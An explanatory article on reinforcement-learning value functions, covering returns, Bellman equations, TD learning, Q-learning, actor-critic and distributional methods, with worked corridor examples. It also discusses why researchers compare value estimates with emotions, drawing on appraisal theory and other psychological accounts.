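# Value functions in reinforcement learning: how they differ from reward, and why they are compared with emotions

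## What is reinforcement learning, and what do psychologists mean by emotion?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions maximize a numerical signal called reward. Most methods depend on a value function, an estimate of how much reward the program can expect from a given situation onwards. On most accounts, emotions such as fear of a predator or relief at good news are responses of people and other animals to things that matter to them.

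People compare value functions with emotions because the two seem to play similar roles. Someone who feels dread on opening a letter from the bank has an assessment of how things will go before any money leaves the account. A value function gives a learning program a roughly similar assessment. Sutton and Barto (2018), in their widely used textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, liken reward to pleasure and pain, and value to a "more refined and farsighted judgment" of how pleased or displeased we are with our surroundings. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that the machine-learning analogue of emotion "should be some kind of a value function thing". Definitions of emotion from psychology also support the comparison. Moerland, Broekens and Jonker (2017), in *Emotion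 in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots*, compare two common ones, which define emotion as a push towards action and as feedback that shapes later behaviour. They found that both tie emotion to the selection of actions and treat it as broadly good for the individual's survival.

People who compare value functions with emotions may be making any of three claims, which differ greatly in strength. The weakest is that emotions do a similar job to value estimates. A stronger claim is that the brain computes such estimates in much the same way as learning algorithms do. The strongest is that an agent with value estimates feels something. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the others, and all of them depend on how "value" and "emotion" are defined.

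### Agents, states and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the learner is called the agent, and everything it interacts with is its environment. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a number called the reward. The agent picks actions according to a rule called its policy, which may name one action for each state or give each available action a probability. The agent learns by changing its policy based on experience. It has to try actions and see what rewards follow, because it isn't given the correct action. In supervised learning, by contrast, a program studies examples with the right answers attached.

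The terms "action" and "state" are broad. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Sutton and Barto's book, gives the voltage applied to a motor and the decision to go to graduate school as examples of actions. A state can be a sensor reading or something mental, such as being unsure where an object is or having just been surprised.

Sutton and Barto treat whatever an agent cannot change at will as part of its environment. An animal's environment therefore includes parts of its own body, such as its muscles and sense organs. It also includes the animal's rewards, even though its body presumably computes them. Sutton and Barto place rewards outside the agent because the reward defines the task, and an agent that could set its own rewards arbitrarily would have no fixed task to learn. This convention can easily cause confusion in discussions of emotion. If the pleasure of a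 meal is a reward, then in these terms it comes from the person's environment, although it happens inside the person's head.

A reward is a single number, and the agent's objective is to maximise the total it receives over the long run. This rests on an assumption that Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, which says that everything we mean by goals and purposes comes down to maximising the expected total of one such number. They support it with examples of how flexible the scheme has proved. A robot learning to walk can receive reward in proportion to its forward motion, a robot in a maze can lose 1 for every step before it escapes, and a chess program can receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. An engineer set the task in each of these examples, so they do not settle the harder question of whether a person's concerns for food, company and self-respect also add up on one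 scale.

### Return, discounting and a corridor

What the agent tries to make large is the return, the sum of the rewards from a given step onwards. For a task with a natural end, such as a game or one trip through a maze, a plain sum will do. Each such run is an episode. For a task that goes on indefinitely the plain sum breaks down: an agent that earns 1 at every step for ever has an infinite return, and so has an agent that earns 2, which leaves no way to prefer the second. The usual remedy is to shrink later rewards by a discount factor, written γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1. The return after step t is then

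Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where R stands for the reward at each step. The next reward counts in full, the one after it counts γ times as much, the one after that γ² times as much. With γ at 0.9, an endless run of 1s has a return of 1/(1 − 0.9), which is 10, and an endless run of 2s has a return of 20.

Consider a corridor of three states in a row, A, B and C. The agent starts in A and its policy is to move one place forward at every step. It receives nothing for moving from A to B and nothing for moving from B to C. Leaving C pays 10 and ends the episode. With γ at 0.9, the return from A is

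0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

Another way to get the same figure is to work backwards from the end. This works because the return at one step equals the next reward plus γ times the return at the following step, or Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning depends on this relation. The return from C is 10, so the return from B is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the return from A is 0 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

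The discount factor γ determines how much the distant reward matters at the start of the corridor. The return from A is 10 when γ = 1 and 2.5 when γ = 0.5. When γ = 0, the return from A is 0, because the agent counts only the next reward, and the next reward is 10 only in C.

Discounting also gives the agent a reason to reach rewards sooner. If the agent could stand still, waiting one step in A before setting off would reduce its return from 8.1 to 7.29. Sutton and Barto illustrate this point with a puzzle. A designer gives a maze robot a reward of 1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, adds up the rewards without discounting, and finds that the robot never gets better at escaping. Every escape gives a return of exactly 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so the robot gains nothing by escaping faster. Either a discount factor below 1 or a small penalty for each step would make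 the return higher for faster escapes.

### The Markov decision process

This kind of problem is formally called a Markov decision process, or MDP. Moerland and colleagues define it by five things: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor. In the corridor example, the states are A, B and C, plus an end state where nothing further happens. The only action needed is "forward", which leads to the next state with probability 1. The reward is 10 for leaving C and 0 otherwise, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. An MDP describes only the problem, so it doesn't include the policy, which is how the agent chooses its actions.

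"Markov" means that the current state and action are enough to determine the probabilities of what comes next, so knowing the earlier history would add nothing. The corridor meets this condition because an agent in C will receive 10 on leaving, however it got there. If the exit gave the reward only to an agent that had picked up a key in A, the state would also have to record whether the agent had the key. Sutton and Barto therefore treat the condition as a restriction on what counts as a state, rather than on which problems one may study.

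Nothing in the corridor happens by chance, which makes it simpler than most problems of interest. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, a robot collects empty drink cans in an office and has two states, battery high and battery low. On a low battery it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. A search on a low battery sometimes runs the battery flat, and then somebody has to rescue the robot and the reward is −3. If a successful search brings in 2 cans on average and one search in five ends in a rescue, the expected reward for the step is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−3) = 1. In such a problem the agent cannot know its return in advance. It can only aim for a high expected return, which is the average of all possible returns, weighted by their probabilities. A value function is an estimate of the expected return.

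### Emotion, mood and feeling

Psychology has no definition of emotion as tidy as the five-part definition of an MDP. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) uses the running example of a hiker who suddenly meets a grizzly bear. The hiker's fear has several components: an evaluation of the bear as dangerous, a faster heartbeat, an unpleasant feeling, a characteristic facial expression, a tendency to flee, and attention fixed on the bear. Most researchers accept that typical episodes of emotion have components like these, but they disagree about which ones an episode must have to be an emotion.

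An emotion is about something in particular, as when the hiker is afraid of the bear, whereas a mood is more diffuse and need not concern any particular event, person or object. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood* distinguishes them by cause: an emotion is closely tied to one event, and a mood reflects the cumulative effect of many. Duration is a less reliable criterion, although writers often add that moods last longer. *Frontal EEG Asymmetry of Mood* describes work by Beedie and colleagues, who collected the distinctions that academics and lay people make between emotion and mood, and found emotion described as both shorter and longer than mood. Having a specific cause and being directed at something separated the two more reliably. Some philosophers still dispute the criterion of directedness, because they hold that a mood is directed at the world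 as a whole.

Researchers who study animals cannot ask their subjects what they feel, so they have had to be careful about whether an emotional state must also be a conscious experience. *Tackling challenges in the study of animal emotions* uses "affect" for states with a positive or negative character, whether or not the animal consciously experiences them, and "feelings" for the conscious experience, which some species may lack. This distinction lets researchers study whether a rat is in a negative state without first deciding whether the rat suffers.

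Psychologists also describe an affective state by its valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and its arousal, which is how activated it is, from sluggish to agitated. *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* gives an example of each combination: elation is pleasant with high arousal, calm is pleasant with low arousal, anger is unpleasant with high arousal, and sadness is unpleasant with low arousal. The psychologist James Russell calls a person's position on these two scales core affect, and psychologists who follow him hold that everybody always has a core affect, even when they aren't having an emotion. A single number that can be positive or negative looks much like valence, but it is less clear what in a value function would correspond to arousal. The two scales are also too coarse to distinguish some emotions, and Moerland and colleagues give the example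 of anger and disgust.

### Appraisal, and the dispute over definitions

Appraisal theory is the part of psychology that comes closest to the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The same event can make one person angry and leave another amused, so the theory explains emotions by appraisal, a person's evaluation of what an event means for his or her goals and needs. Magda Arnold, who began the systematic study of appraisal in 1960, proposed three dimensions: whether the thing is good or bad, present or absent, and easy or hard to attain or avoid. Fear follows from appraising something as bad, not yet here, and hard to avoid, while joy follows from appraising something as good, present, and easy to keep. Later theorists added dimensions. Richard Lazarus had six, including who deserves the blame or credit, and Klaus Scherer and colleagues distinguish sixteen checks.

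Rainer Reisenzein's version is particularly easy to imagine as a program. He proposes that the mind compares each new belief with the person's existing beliefs and desires. For example, a voter might want a candidate to win but expect her to lose. When the voter learns that she won, the mismatch with the old belief produces surprise, the match with the desire produces pleasure, and the two blend into happiness.

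Moerland and colleagues object that appraisal theories describe the structure of emotion well but explain poorly where the appraisals come from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports a long-standing complaint about the evidence, much of which consists of what people say about their own emotions. Critics argue that such reports reflect what people think would make anger or guilt appropriate, which may not be what causes those emotions. An appraisal theory is an account of how emotions arise and how they differ from one another, so a psychologist can accept one and still hold any of several views about what an emotion is.

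Psychologists do not agree on what emotion is, and they have not been moving toward agreement. *The Human Affectome* (Schiller, Yu and Alia-Klein, 2024) describes decades in which theories multiplied instead of merging, because researchers began from different assumptions about what affective phenomena are and how they work. Any claim that emotion is like something else therefore depends on a definition of emotion, and the choice of definition can determine whether the claim holds.

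The encyclopedia sorts theories of emotion into three traditions, which differ on whether a value estimate could count as an emotion. In the feeling tradition, an emotion is a distinctive conscious experience. William James, its best-known modern representative, identified emotion with the feeling of changes in one's own body, so that we are afraid because we tremble. On that view, a number in a program with no body and no experience is a poor candidate. The evaluative tradition defines emotions as evaluations of one's circumstances, or as states that involve them. A value estimate at least partly fits this definition because it evaluates the agent's circumstances. The motivational tradition identifies an emotion with a readiness to act, so to be angry is to be prepared to strike or shout. The closest equivalent in a reinforcement learning agent is arguably its policy, which determines the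 next action, and the value function would matter only through its influence on the policy.

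## What is a value function?

In the corridor, an agent that always moves forward gets a return of 8.1 from A, 9 from B and 10 from C. These three numbers are the value function of the policy "always move forward". In general, the value of a state under a policy is the expected return, meaning the average over possible outcomes, when an agent starts in that state and follows the policy from then on.

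### State values and action values

In symbols, the value of state s under a policy π is

Vπ(s) = Eπ[Gₜ | Sₜ = s]

where Eπ stands for the average when the agent follows π, and the vertical bar means "given that". An action value is the same kind of average with the first action fixed in advance. The agent takes action a in state s, whatever its policy would have chosen, and follows the policy afterwards:

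Qπ(s, a) = Eπ[Gₜ | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

*Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates state values and action values with a hole of golf. Each stroke gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting, so the value of a ball's position is minus the number of strokes still to come. A player who always putts needs six strokes from the tee, so under that policy the tee has a value of −6. A sand trap has a value of minus infinity, because putting never gets the ball out. A player who starts with the driver and then always picks the better club needs two drives and a putt, so the action value of the driver at the tee is −3.

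### The Bellman equation

Working out a value by listing every possible future is hopeless in most tasks. The relation Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁ offers a shortcut. Take the average of both sides, given that the agent is in state s and follows π. The left side is then Vπ(s) by definition. On the right, the average of Gₜ₊₁ depends only on which state comes next, thanks to the Markov condition, and for each possible next state it is simply that state's value. This gives the Bellman equation:

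Vπ(s) = Eπ[Rₜ₊₁ + γVπ(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

The value of a state is the expected next reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. With the probabilities written out, the equation becomes

Vπ(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r | s, a) [r + γVπ(s′)]

where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a, and p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that the environment responds with next state s′ and reward r.

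In the corridor every probability is 1 and the end state is worth 0, so solving the equation means working backwards from C, as before. Each step of the calculation uses only the next reward and the next state's value, yet V(A) fully accounts for a reward three steps away.

The method also works when there is no end to work back from. Each state has one equation, and as long as γ is below 1, the true values are the only numbers that satisfy them all. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes an agent moving at random on a grid of 25 squares, with γ at 0.9. Bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1, and two special squares give rewards of 10 and 5 and move the agent elsewhere. The central square has a value of 0.7, and its four neighbours have values of 2.3, 0.7, 0.4 and −0.4. Moves to these neighbours give no reward, so the central square's value is 0.9 times their average of 0.75, which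 is 0.675, or 0.7 when rounded.

### Advantage and the best action

So far the agent in the corridor has had no choices to make. Suppose B also has a side door, which ends the episode with a reward of 5, and the agent's policy in B is to go forward half the time and take the side door half the time. C is still worth 10, so

Q(B, forward) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9

Q(B, side door) = 5

V(B) = 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5 = 7

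V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × 7 = 6.3

A state's value is always the average of its action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action.

The advantage of an action is Q(s, a) minus V(s), or how much better the action is than what the agent does on average in that state. At B, going forward has an advantage of 9 − 7 = 2, and the side door has an advantage of 5 − 7 = −2. Going forward from B is worth 9 whatever the agent usually does there, but its advantage depends on the agent's habits. If the agent always takes the side door, V(B) is 5 and going forward has an advantage of 4. If it always goes forward, V(B) is 9 and the advantage is 0.

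The optimal value of a state, V\*(s), is the highest value that any policy can achieve from it. The optimal action value, Q\*(s, a), is the highest expected return from starting with action a in state s. In the corridor, Q\*(B, forward) is 9 and Q\*(B, side door) is 5, so V\*(B) is 9. An agent that has Q\* can act optimally by picking the action with the highest Q\* value in each state. It does not need to know where any action leads, because Q\* already includes the consequences. An agent that has only V\* must look one step ahead, so it needs to know, for example, that "forward" leads to C.

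Optimal values satisfy a Bellman equation of their own, in which the best action replaces the average over actions:

V\*(s) = maxₐ E[Rₜ₊₁ + γV\*(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s, Aₜ = a]

The can-collecting robot shows how this equation works when outcomes depend on chance. As before, a search on a low battery has an expected reward of 1, because one search in five ends in a rescue, after which the battery is full again. Suppose also that a search on a high battery brings in 2 cans and leaves the battery low one time in five, that waiting brings in 1 can, and that γ is 0.9. Solving the equations for the two battery levels gives a value of about 16.9 for a high battery and 15.3 for a low one. On a low battery, the action values are 15.3 for recharging, 15.0 for searching and 14.7 for waiting. Recharging is therefore the best action, although it is the only one that earns nothing on the next step.

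### What a value depends on

A value depends on the policy, the reward function and the discount factor. The first row of this table repeats the earlier example of the corridor with the side door and the half-and-half policy, and each later row changes one part of it.

| Change | Q(B, forward) | Q(B, side door) | V(B) | V(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 | 7 | 6.3 |
| Policy: always take the side door | 9 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
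| Reward: leaving C pays 4 | 3.6 | 5 | 4.3 | 3.87 |
| Discount factor: γ = 0.4 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 1.8 |

The new policy lowers V(B) and V(A) but does not change the action values in B, because the agent makes no choices after B. The smaller reward and the lower discount factor both make the side door the better action. With the original rewards, the two actions have equal value when γ is 0.5. Two agents can therefore assign different values to the same state and both be correct.

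The policy can greatly affect a state's value. In the 25-square grid, the bottom right corner has a value of −2.0 for an agent that wanders at random, because it keeps bumping into the edges. Under the optimal policy, the same corner has a value of 11.7.

Sutton and Barto also describe "general value functions", which predict the discounted total of any signal, such as a sound or a colour sensation, and not only of reward. They say "value function" may be a misnomer for these and suggest "forecast" instead. A forecast can affect behaviour without the agent comparing action values. For example, people learn to predict a poke in the eye, but the blink this prediction triggers is a product of evolution. Sutton and Barto suggest that the links from fear to freezing and to a faster heartbeat can also be built in.

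### True values and estimates

All the values calculated so far are true values. The environment, the policy and the discount factor together determine V and Q, whether or not anyone has worked them out. An agent that chooses its moves by rolling dice has a value function in this sense, just as a roulette player has an expected loss even if he has never thought about it.

A learning agent stores a value estimate, its own approximation to V or Q. In a small task, this can be a table with one entry for each state or each pair of state and action. In a large task, it is usually a function with adjustable weights, such as a neural network, that takes in a description of the state and outputs a number. Agents have to rely on estimates in tasks as large as backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ positions. According to *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, solving backgammon's Bellman equation exactly would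 take thousands of years on the fastest computers of 2018.

A wrong estimate can keep an agent from getting the experience that would correct it. Suppose an agent in the corridor starts with 0 in every entry of its table and takes the side door on its first visit to B. After learning from that visit, it estimates 5 for the side door and still 0 for going forward. If it always picks the action with the higher estimate, it will keep taking the side door and never find out that going forward is worth 9. Its estimate of V(B) will be 5, which is correct for the policy it follows but lower than the value of B under a better policy. Learning agents therefore need some way of trying actions that look worse.

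Value estimates also tend to be less accurate for states that an agent rarely encounters. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the early 1990s, played extremely well against experts, but it may have misjudged a large fraction of possible positions because those positions never come up in expert games.

Some agents have no value estimates. Evolutionary methods run many policies, keep the ones that collect the most reward, and make random variations on them. Every policy they produce has a true value function, but nothing in the program estimates the value of any state. Saying that an agent "has a value function" can therefore mean only that its policy has a true value function, as every policy does, or that the agent also estimates values.

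The comparison with emotion applies to the agent's estimate of value, not to the true value function. A hiker's fear is a state that affects what he does next, and it can be mistaken, as when he panics at a tree stump that looks like a bear. A value estimate is likewise a state of the agent, and it can be too high or too low. The true value function is the standard for judging estimates, so it cannot be mistaken, and the agent need not represent it.

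### From checkers to Go

The idea of a value function comes partly from control engineering and partly from game-playing programs. In the mid-1950s, the mathematician Richard Bellman and others studied how to control a system to get the best result over time. They used a function they called the "optimal return function", and its equation is now known as the Bellman equation. Their methods assumed complete knowledge of the system and mostly involved no learning.

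In 1950 Claude Shannon suggested that a chess program could score positions with an evaluation function and might improve its play by adjusting that function. Arthur Samuel applied a similar idea to checkers in his first learning program, which he completed in 1955. It scored a position by a weighted sum of features, such as how many more pieces it had than its opponent. After each side had moved, it looked ahead from the new position and adjusted its weights to bring the earlier score closer to the result of that search.

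Samuel's program made its scores consistent from one position to the next, as the Bellman equation requires, but it received no reward for winning. Consistency determines the true values only when the equations include rewards. Samuel pointed out that a function that gave every position the same score would also be consistent, and he tried to prevent this by fixing a large weight on the piece advantage. The program still sometimes got worse over long runs of play against itself, and he had to set its largest weight back to zero to get it improving again. Sutton and Barto suggest that this may have jolted the program out of scores that were consistent but had little to do with winning.

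Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon, received a reward for winning. Its neural network estimated the probability of winning from each position, and the program chose the move that led to the highest estimate. After about 300,000 games against itself, the first version played roughly as well as the best earlier programs, which had relied on expert knowledge of the game. A later version was close to the best human players. In 2015 the AI company DeepMind published results for DQN, a program that learned to play Atari video games from the images on the screen. Its network estimated an action value for each possible action, and each game had at most 18 actions.

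Go was harder, because nobody could write a good evaluation function for it. In 2002 an expert predicted that nobody would ever find a simple and reasonable one. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used a 13-layer value network trained on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play. Using only this network to evaluate positions, AlphaGo was already stronger than every other Go program of the time. It played best when it gave equal weight to the network's estimate and the results of quick simulated games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did without the simulated games and used a single network to output both a value and move probabilities.

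### Predicting the spread of returns

The networks in these programs give each state or action a single number, its expected return, which can be a return the agent never gets. For the half-and-half agent in the corridor, B has a value of 7, but the return from B is always either 9 or 5. A certain 5 and a coin toss between 0 and 10 also have the same expected return, although most people would feel differently about them.

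Distributional reinforcement learning addresses this by estimating the probability of each possible return. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, argued that this distribution should have a central role in the field. They write Z for the random return, whose average is Q, and it obeys a Bellman equation too:

Z(s, a) ≗ R(s, a) + γZ(S′, A′)

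The symbol ≗ here means that the two sides have the same probability distribution. In the corridor, the return from B is 5 or 9 with equal probability. Discounting shrinks these to 4.5 and 8.1, and the move from A to B adds a reward of 0. The return from A is therefore 4.5 or 8.1 with equal probability, with an average of 6.3, as before.

A program can rarely store a full distribution exactly, because the space of possible distributions has infinitely many dimensions (*Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). Bellemare and colleagues approximated it with 51 evenly spaced returns between −10 and 10. They changed DQN's network to output a probability for each of these returns for every action, and called the resulting agent C51. In their example from the game Space Invaders, three of the actions would fire the laser too early and eventually lose the game. For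 those actions, the network put a substantial probability on a return of 0. It kept the possibilities of losing and surviving separate, whereas an ordinary value estimate would have averaged them into one number.

Across 57 Atari games, C51's average score was 701% of a human baseline, against 228% for DQN. A few very high scores inflate such averages, and the paper originally reported 1010% because evaluation runs in one game, Atlantis, had exceeded the usual 30-minute limit. The medians, 178% for C51 and 79% for DQN, are a safer comparison. The improvement is surprising because C51 still chose actions by their average return and made no other use of the return distribution. Bellemare and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the distribution gives the network a more stable target to learn from, but their experiments do not show which is right. *Near-Minimax-Optimal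 Distributional Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2024) lists later uses of the approach in healthcare, navigation and the discovery of algorithms.

The spread that C51 estimates comes from chance in the environment and in the agent's own choices. An agent can also be uncertain because it doesn't know its environment. *Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) represents this second kind of uncertainty with a probability distribution over the value itself. Suppose an agent always moves forward but doesn't know whether the reward for leaving C is 10 or 0. Every run through the corridor would give the same return, but the agent is unsure whether the value of A is 8.1 or 0. It could find out by going to the end once, whereas the half-and-half agent could never learn from experience which return it will get next time.

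## How does an agent learn its values from experience?

An agent that knows every transition probability and reward can calculate its values from the Bellman equation. Most agents lack that knowledge and have to learn from the states they pass through and the rewards they receive. In Monte Carlo estimation, the agent waits until an episode ends, works out the return that followed each state, and moves its estimate for each state towards that return. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, it waits only one step, then moves its estimate for the previous state towards the reward it received plus the discounted estimate for the new state.

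Sutton and Barto illustrate the difference between Monte Carlo estimation and TD learning with a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute drive home. After 25 minutes he is stuck in a traffic jam and expects to need another 25. With Monte Carlo estimation, he can't correct his original estimate until he gets home and knows how long the drive took, but with TD learning he can start moving it towards 50 minutes while he is still in the jam.

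### The TD error

The Monte Carlo update is

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Gₜ − V(Sₜ)]

The arrow means the right-hand side replaces the old estimate. The learning rate α (alpha), a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves toward the observed return. With α at 0.5, it moves halfway.

The simplest TD method, TD(0), puts a different target in place of the return:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)]

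The expression in square brackets is the TD error, usually written δₜ (delta). Rₜ₊₁ is the reward the agent has just received. γV(Sₜ₊₁) is what the agent now expects from the next state onwards, discounted by one step. Their sum is a new estimate of the return from Sₜ, and V(Sₜ) is the old estimate. The error is positive when the step turned out better than the agent expected and negative when it turned out worse.

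The reward is the only observed part of the new estimate, and the rest is still an estimate. Sutton and Barto describe this as learning "a guess from a guess", and it is called bootstrapping.

### Three trips down the corridor

In the original corridor, without the side door, the agent moves from A to B to C and receives a reward of 10 for leaving C. The table shows how TD(0) updates the estimates when they all start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

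| Episode | Error leaving A | Error leaving B | Error leaving C | V(A) after | V(B) after | V(C) after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 4.5 | 5 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 2.03 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

In the first episode, only the step out of C produces an error. V(C) is 5 by the second episode, so the agent gets an error of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 when it moves from B to C, although that step gives no reward. In the third episode, an error occurs at A for the first time. The error at C halves with each episode, while the error at A grows to about 3.04 in the fourth episode, stays there in the fifth, and then shrinks. Neuroscientists later compared this backward movement of the error from C to A with the activity of dopamine neurons.

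Monte Carlo estimation would have changed all three estimates after the first episode. The returns were 8.1, 9 and 10, so moving each estimate halfway from 0 to its return gives V(A) = 4.05, V(B) = 4.5 and V(C) = 5. TD(0) takes five episodes to bring V(A) to 4.05.

If the estimates stay fixed during an episode, the Monte Carlo error for a state equals the discounted sum of the TD errors from that state onwards. For A in the first episode, the sum is 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

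### Why an estimate can be a better target than the outcome

Nothing in the corridor is random, which favours Monte Carlo estimation. When luck affects the outcome, the return from one episode can be a poor guide to the average return. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives the example of a player who knows from long experience that a certain position loses 90% of the time. In one game, an unfamiliar position leads her to the bad one, but she wins anyway. Monte Carlo estimation would count the unfamiliar position as a winning one, while TD learning would count it as bad because it led to a position that usually loses. TD learning's conclusion is better if the 90% figure is right.

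In an example from Sutton and Barto, an agent has visited state Y in eight episodes. Each episode ended there, six with a reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. The agent visited state X in only one of these episodes, when it moved from X to Y without a reward and then got 0. Monte Carlo estimation gives X a value of 0, because that is the only return the agent has seen from X. If TD(0) goes over the same eight episodes repeatedly, it gives X a value of 0.75, the same as Y. The Monte Carlo answer fits the past data perfectly, but the TD answer should predict future episodes better if what happens in Y doesn't depend on how the agent got there.

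That condition is the Markov property, and TD learning can go wrong without it. Sutton describes a version of the game in which the bad position always leads to a win if the player reached it from the unfamiliar position. The known 90% chance of losing is then misleading, and the actual outcome is the better target for learning the unfamiliar position's value.

### Q-learning and SARSA

TD learning can also estimate action values, which let an agent choose without knowing where each action leads. One method, SARSA, uses the update

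Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γQ(Sₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

Its name comes from the five items in the update: state, action, reward, next state, next action. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, replaces the value of the next action with the highest action value in the next state:

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)]

Suppose the half-and-half agent from the corridor with the side door already has the correct action values for B, 9 for going forward and 5 for the door. When it moves from A to B, the Q-learning target is always 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The SARSA target is 8.1 if the agent goes forward next and 4.5 if it takes the door, which averages 6.3. SARSA is called an on-policy method because it learns the value of the agent's own behaviour. Q-learning learns the value of acting optimally from B onwards, even though the agent takes the door half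 the time, so it is called off-policy.

Sutton and Barto show the practical effect in a grid with a cliff along one edge. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. The agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate but makes a random move 10% of the time so it keeps exploring. Q-learning finds the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge, so random moves sometimes take the agent off the cliff. SARSA's estimates account for those random moves, so it learns a longer path away from the edge and collects more reward during training. If the agent gradually stopped making random moves, both methods would settle on the shortest path.

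Taking the maximum also tends to make estimates too high. Suppose a state has many actions whose true values are all slightly below 0. The agent's early estimates will be too high for some actions and too low for others, and the highest will probably be above 0. In an example by Sutton and Barto, this makes a Q-learning agent strongly prefer a losing option at first. Double Q-learning largely avoids the problem by using one set of estimates to pick the best action and a second set to evaluate it.

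### Eligibility traces

TD(0) was slow in the corridor because each error changed only the state the agent had just left. An eligibility trace lets one error change earlier states too. The agent keeps a number e(s) for each state, which rises by 1 when the agent visits the state and is multiplied by γλ at every later step. The parameter λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1. After each step, the agent updates every state in proportion to its trace:

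V(s) ← V(s) + αδₜe(s)

When the agent leaves C in the first episode, the trace is 1 for C, 0.9λ for B and 0.81λ² for A. The error of 10 then gives these estimates:

| λ | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 2.59 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 1 | 4.05 | 4.5 | 5 |

TD(λ) is the same as TD(0) when λ is 0, and it gives the Monte Carlo result here when λ is 1. The agent can get that result without storing the whole episode, because the eligibility traces hold everything it needs.

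Sutton tested different values of λ on a random walk. The walker started in the middle of five states and moved left or right with equal probability until it left at one end. The outcome was 1 on the right and 0 on the left, so the correct value of each state was the probability of leaving on the right from there. He used 100 training sets of ten walks each. When he presented each set once, a λ of about 0.3 gave the most accurate estimates and a λ of 1 gave the least accurate. When he presented each set repeatedly until the estimates stopped changing, a λ of 0, known as TD(0), was best. TD(0)'s main handicap is that it is slow to carry information back to earlier states, and repetition gives it time to do so.

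### The actor and the critic

SARSA and Q-learning derive their policy from action values, while an actor–critic agent stores its policy separately. The actor chooses actions, the critic estimates state values, and the same TD error trains both.

Suppose the half-and-half agent is in B and its critic has the correct values, 7 for B and 10 for C. If the agent goes forward, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 7 = 2, so the actor makes going forward more likely in B and the critic raises its estimate for B. If the agent takes the side door, the error is 5 − 7 = −2. The critic then lowers its estimate for B, and the actor makes the side door less likely even though it gives a reward of 5, because 5 is less than the critic's estimate of 7.

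These errors of 2 and −2 are the advantages of the two actions. In general, when the critic's estimates are correct, the average TD error after an action equals the action's advantage. As the agent learns to go forward more often, the value of B rises from 7 towards 9, and the error for going forward shrinks towards 0. The critic therefore has to keep updating its estimates as its TD errors change the policy.

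Sutton, Andrew Barto and Charles Anderson developed an early method of this kind, the Adaptive Heuristic Critic, in 1983 and 1984. Sutton reports that Anderson later combined it with a multi-layer neural network and used the combination to balance a broomstick and solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. Some methods for training language models also use a critic.

### Computing values by simulating ahead

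The methods so far are model-free, meaning the agent learns values without learning how its environment works. A model-based agent has a model, which predicts the next state and reward for a given state and action. It can use the model to simulate what would happen and calculate values from the results.

Model-based evaluation can respond much faster when the world changes. Suppose an agent has learned the best action values for the corridor with the side door, so it always goes forward from B. The reward for leaving C then drops from 10 to 4. A model-based agent that sees this once can record the new reward and recalculate. Going forward from B is now worth 3.6 and taking the side door is worth 5, so the agent takes the door on its next trip.

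A Q-learning agent with α set to 0.5 takes longer. The first low reward reduces its estimate for C from 10 to 7 but leaves its estimate for going forward from B at 9. That estimate falls to 7.65, 6.3, 5.29 and 4.61 over the next four trips, and the agent goes forward on all of them. It switches to the side door on the trip after that.

Planning takes computation, and a wrong model can produce wrong values. The two approaches work well together, as in Sutton and Barto's Dyna-Q. This agent applies the same Q-learning update to real steps and to steps simulated with a learned model. In a maze with 47 states, an agent without simulated steps took about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal performance. With 5 simulated steps for every real one, it took about 5 episodes, and with 50 it took 3.

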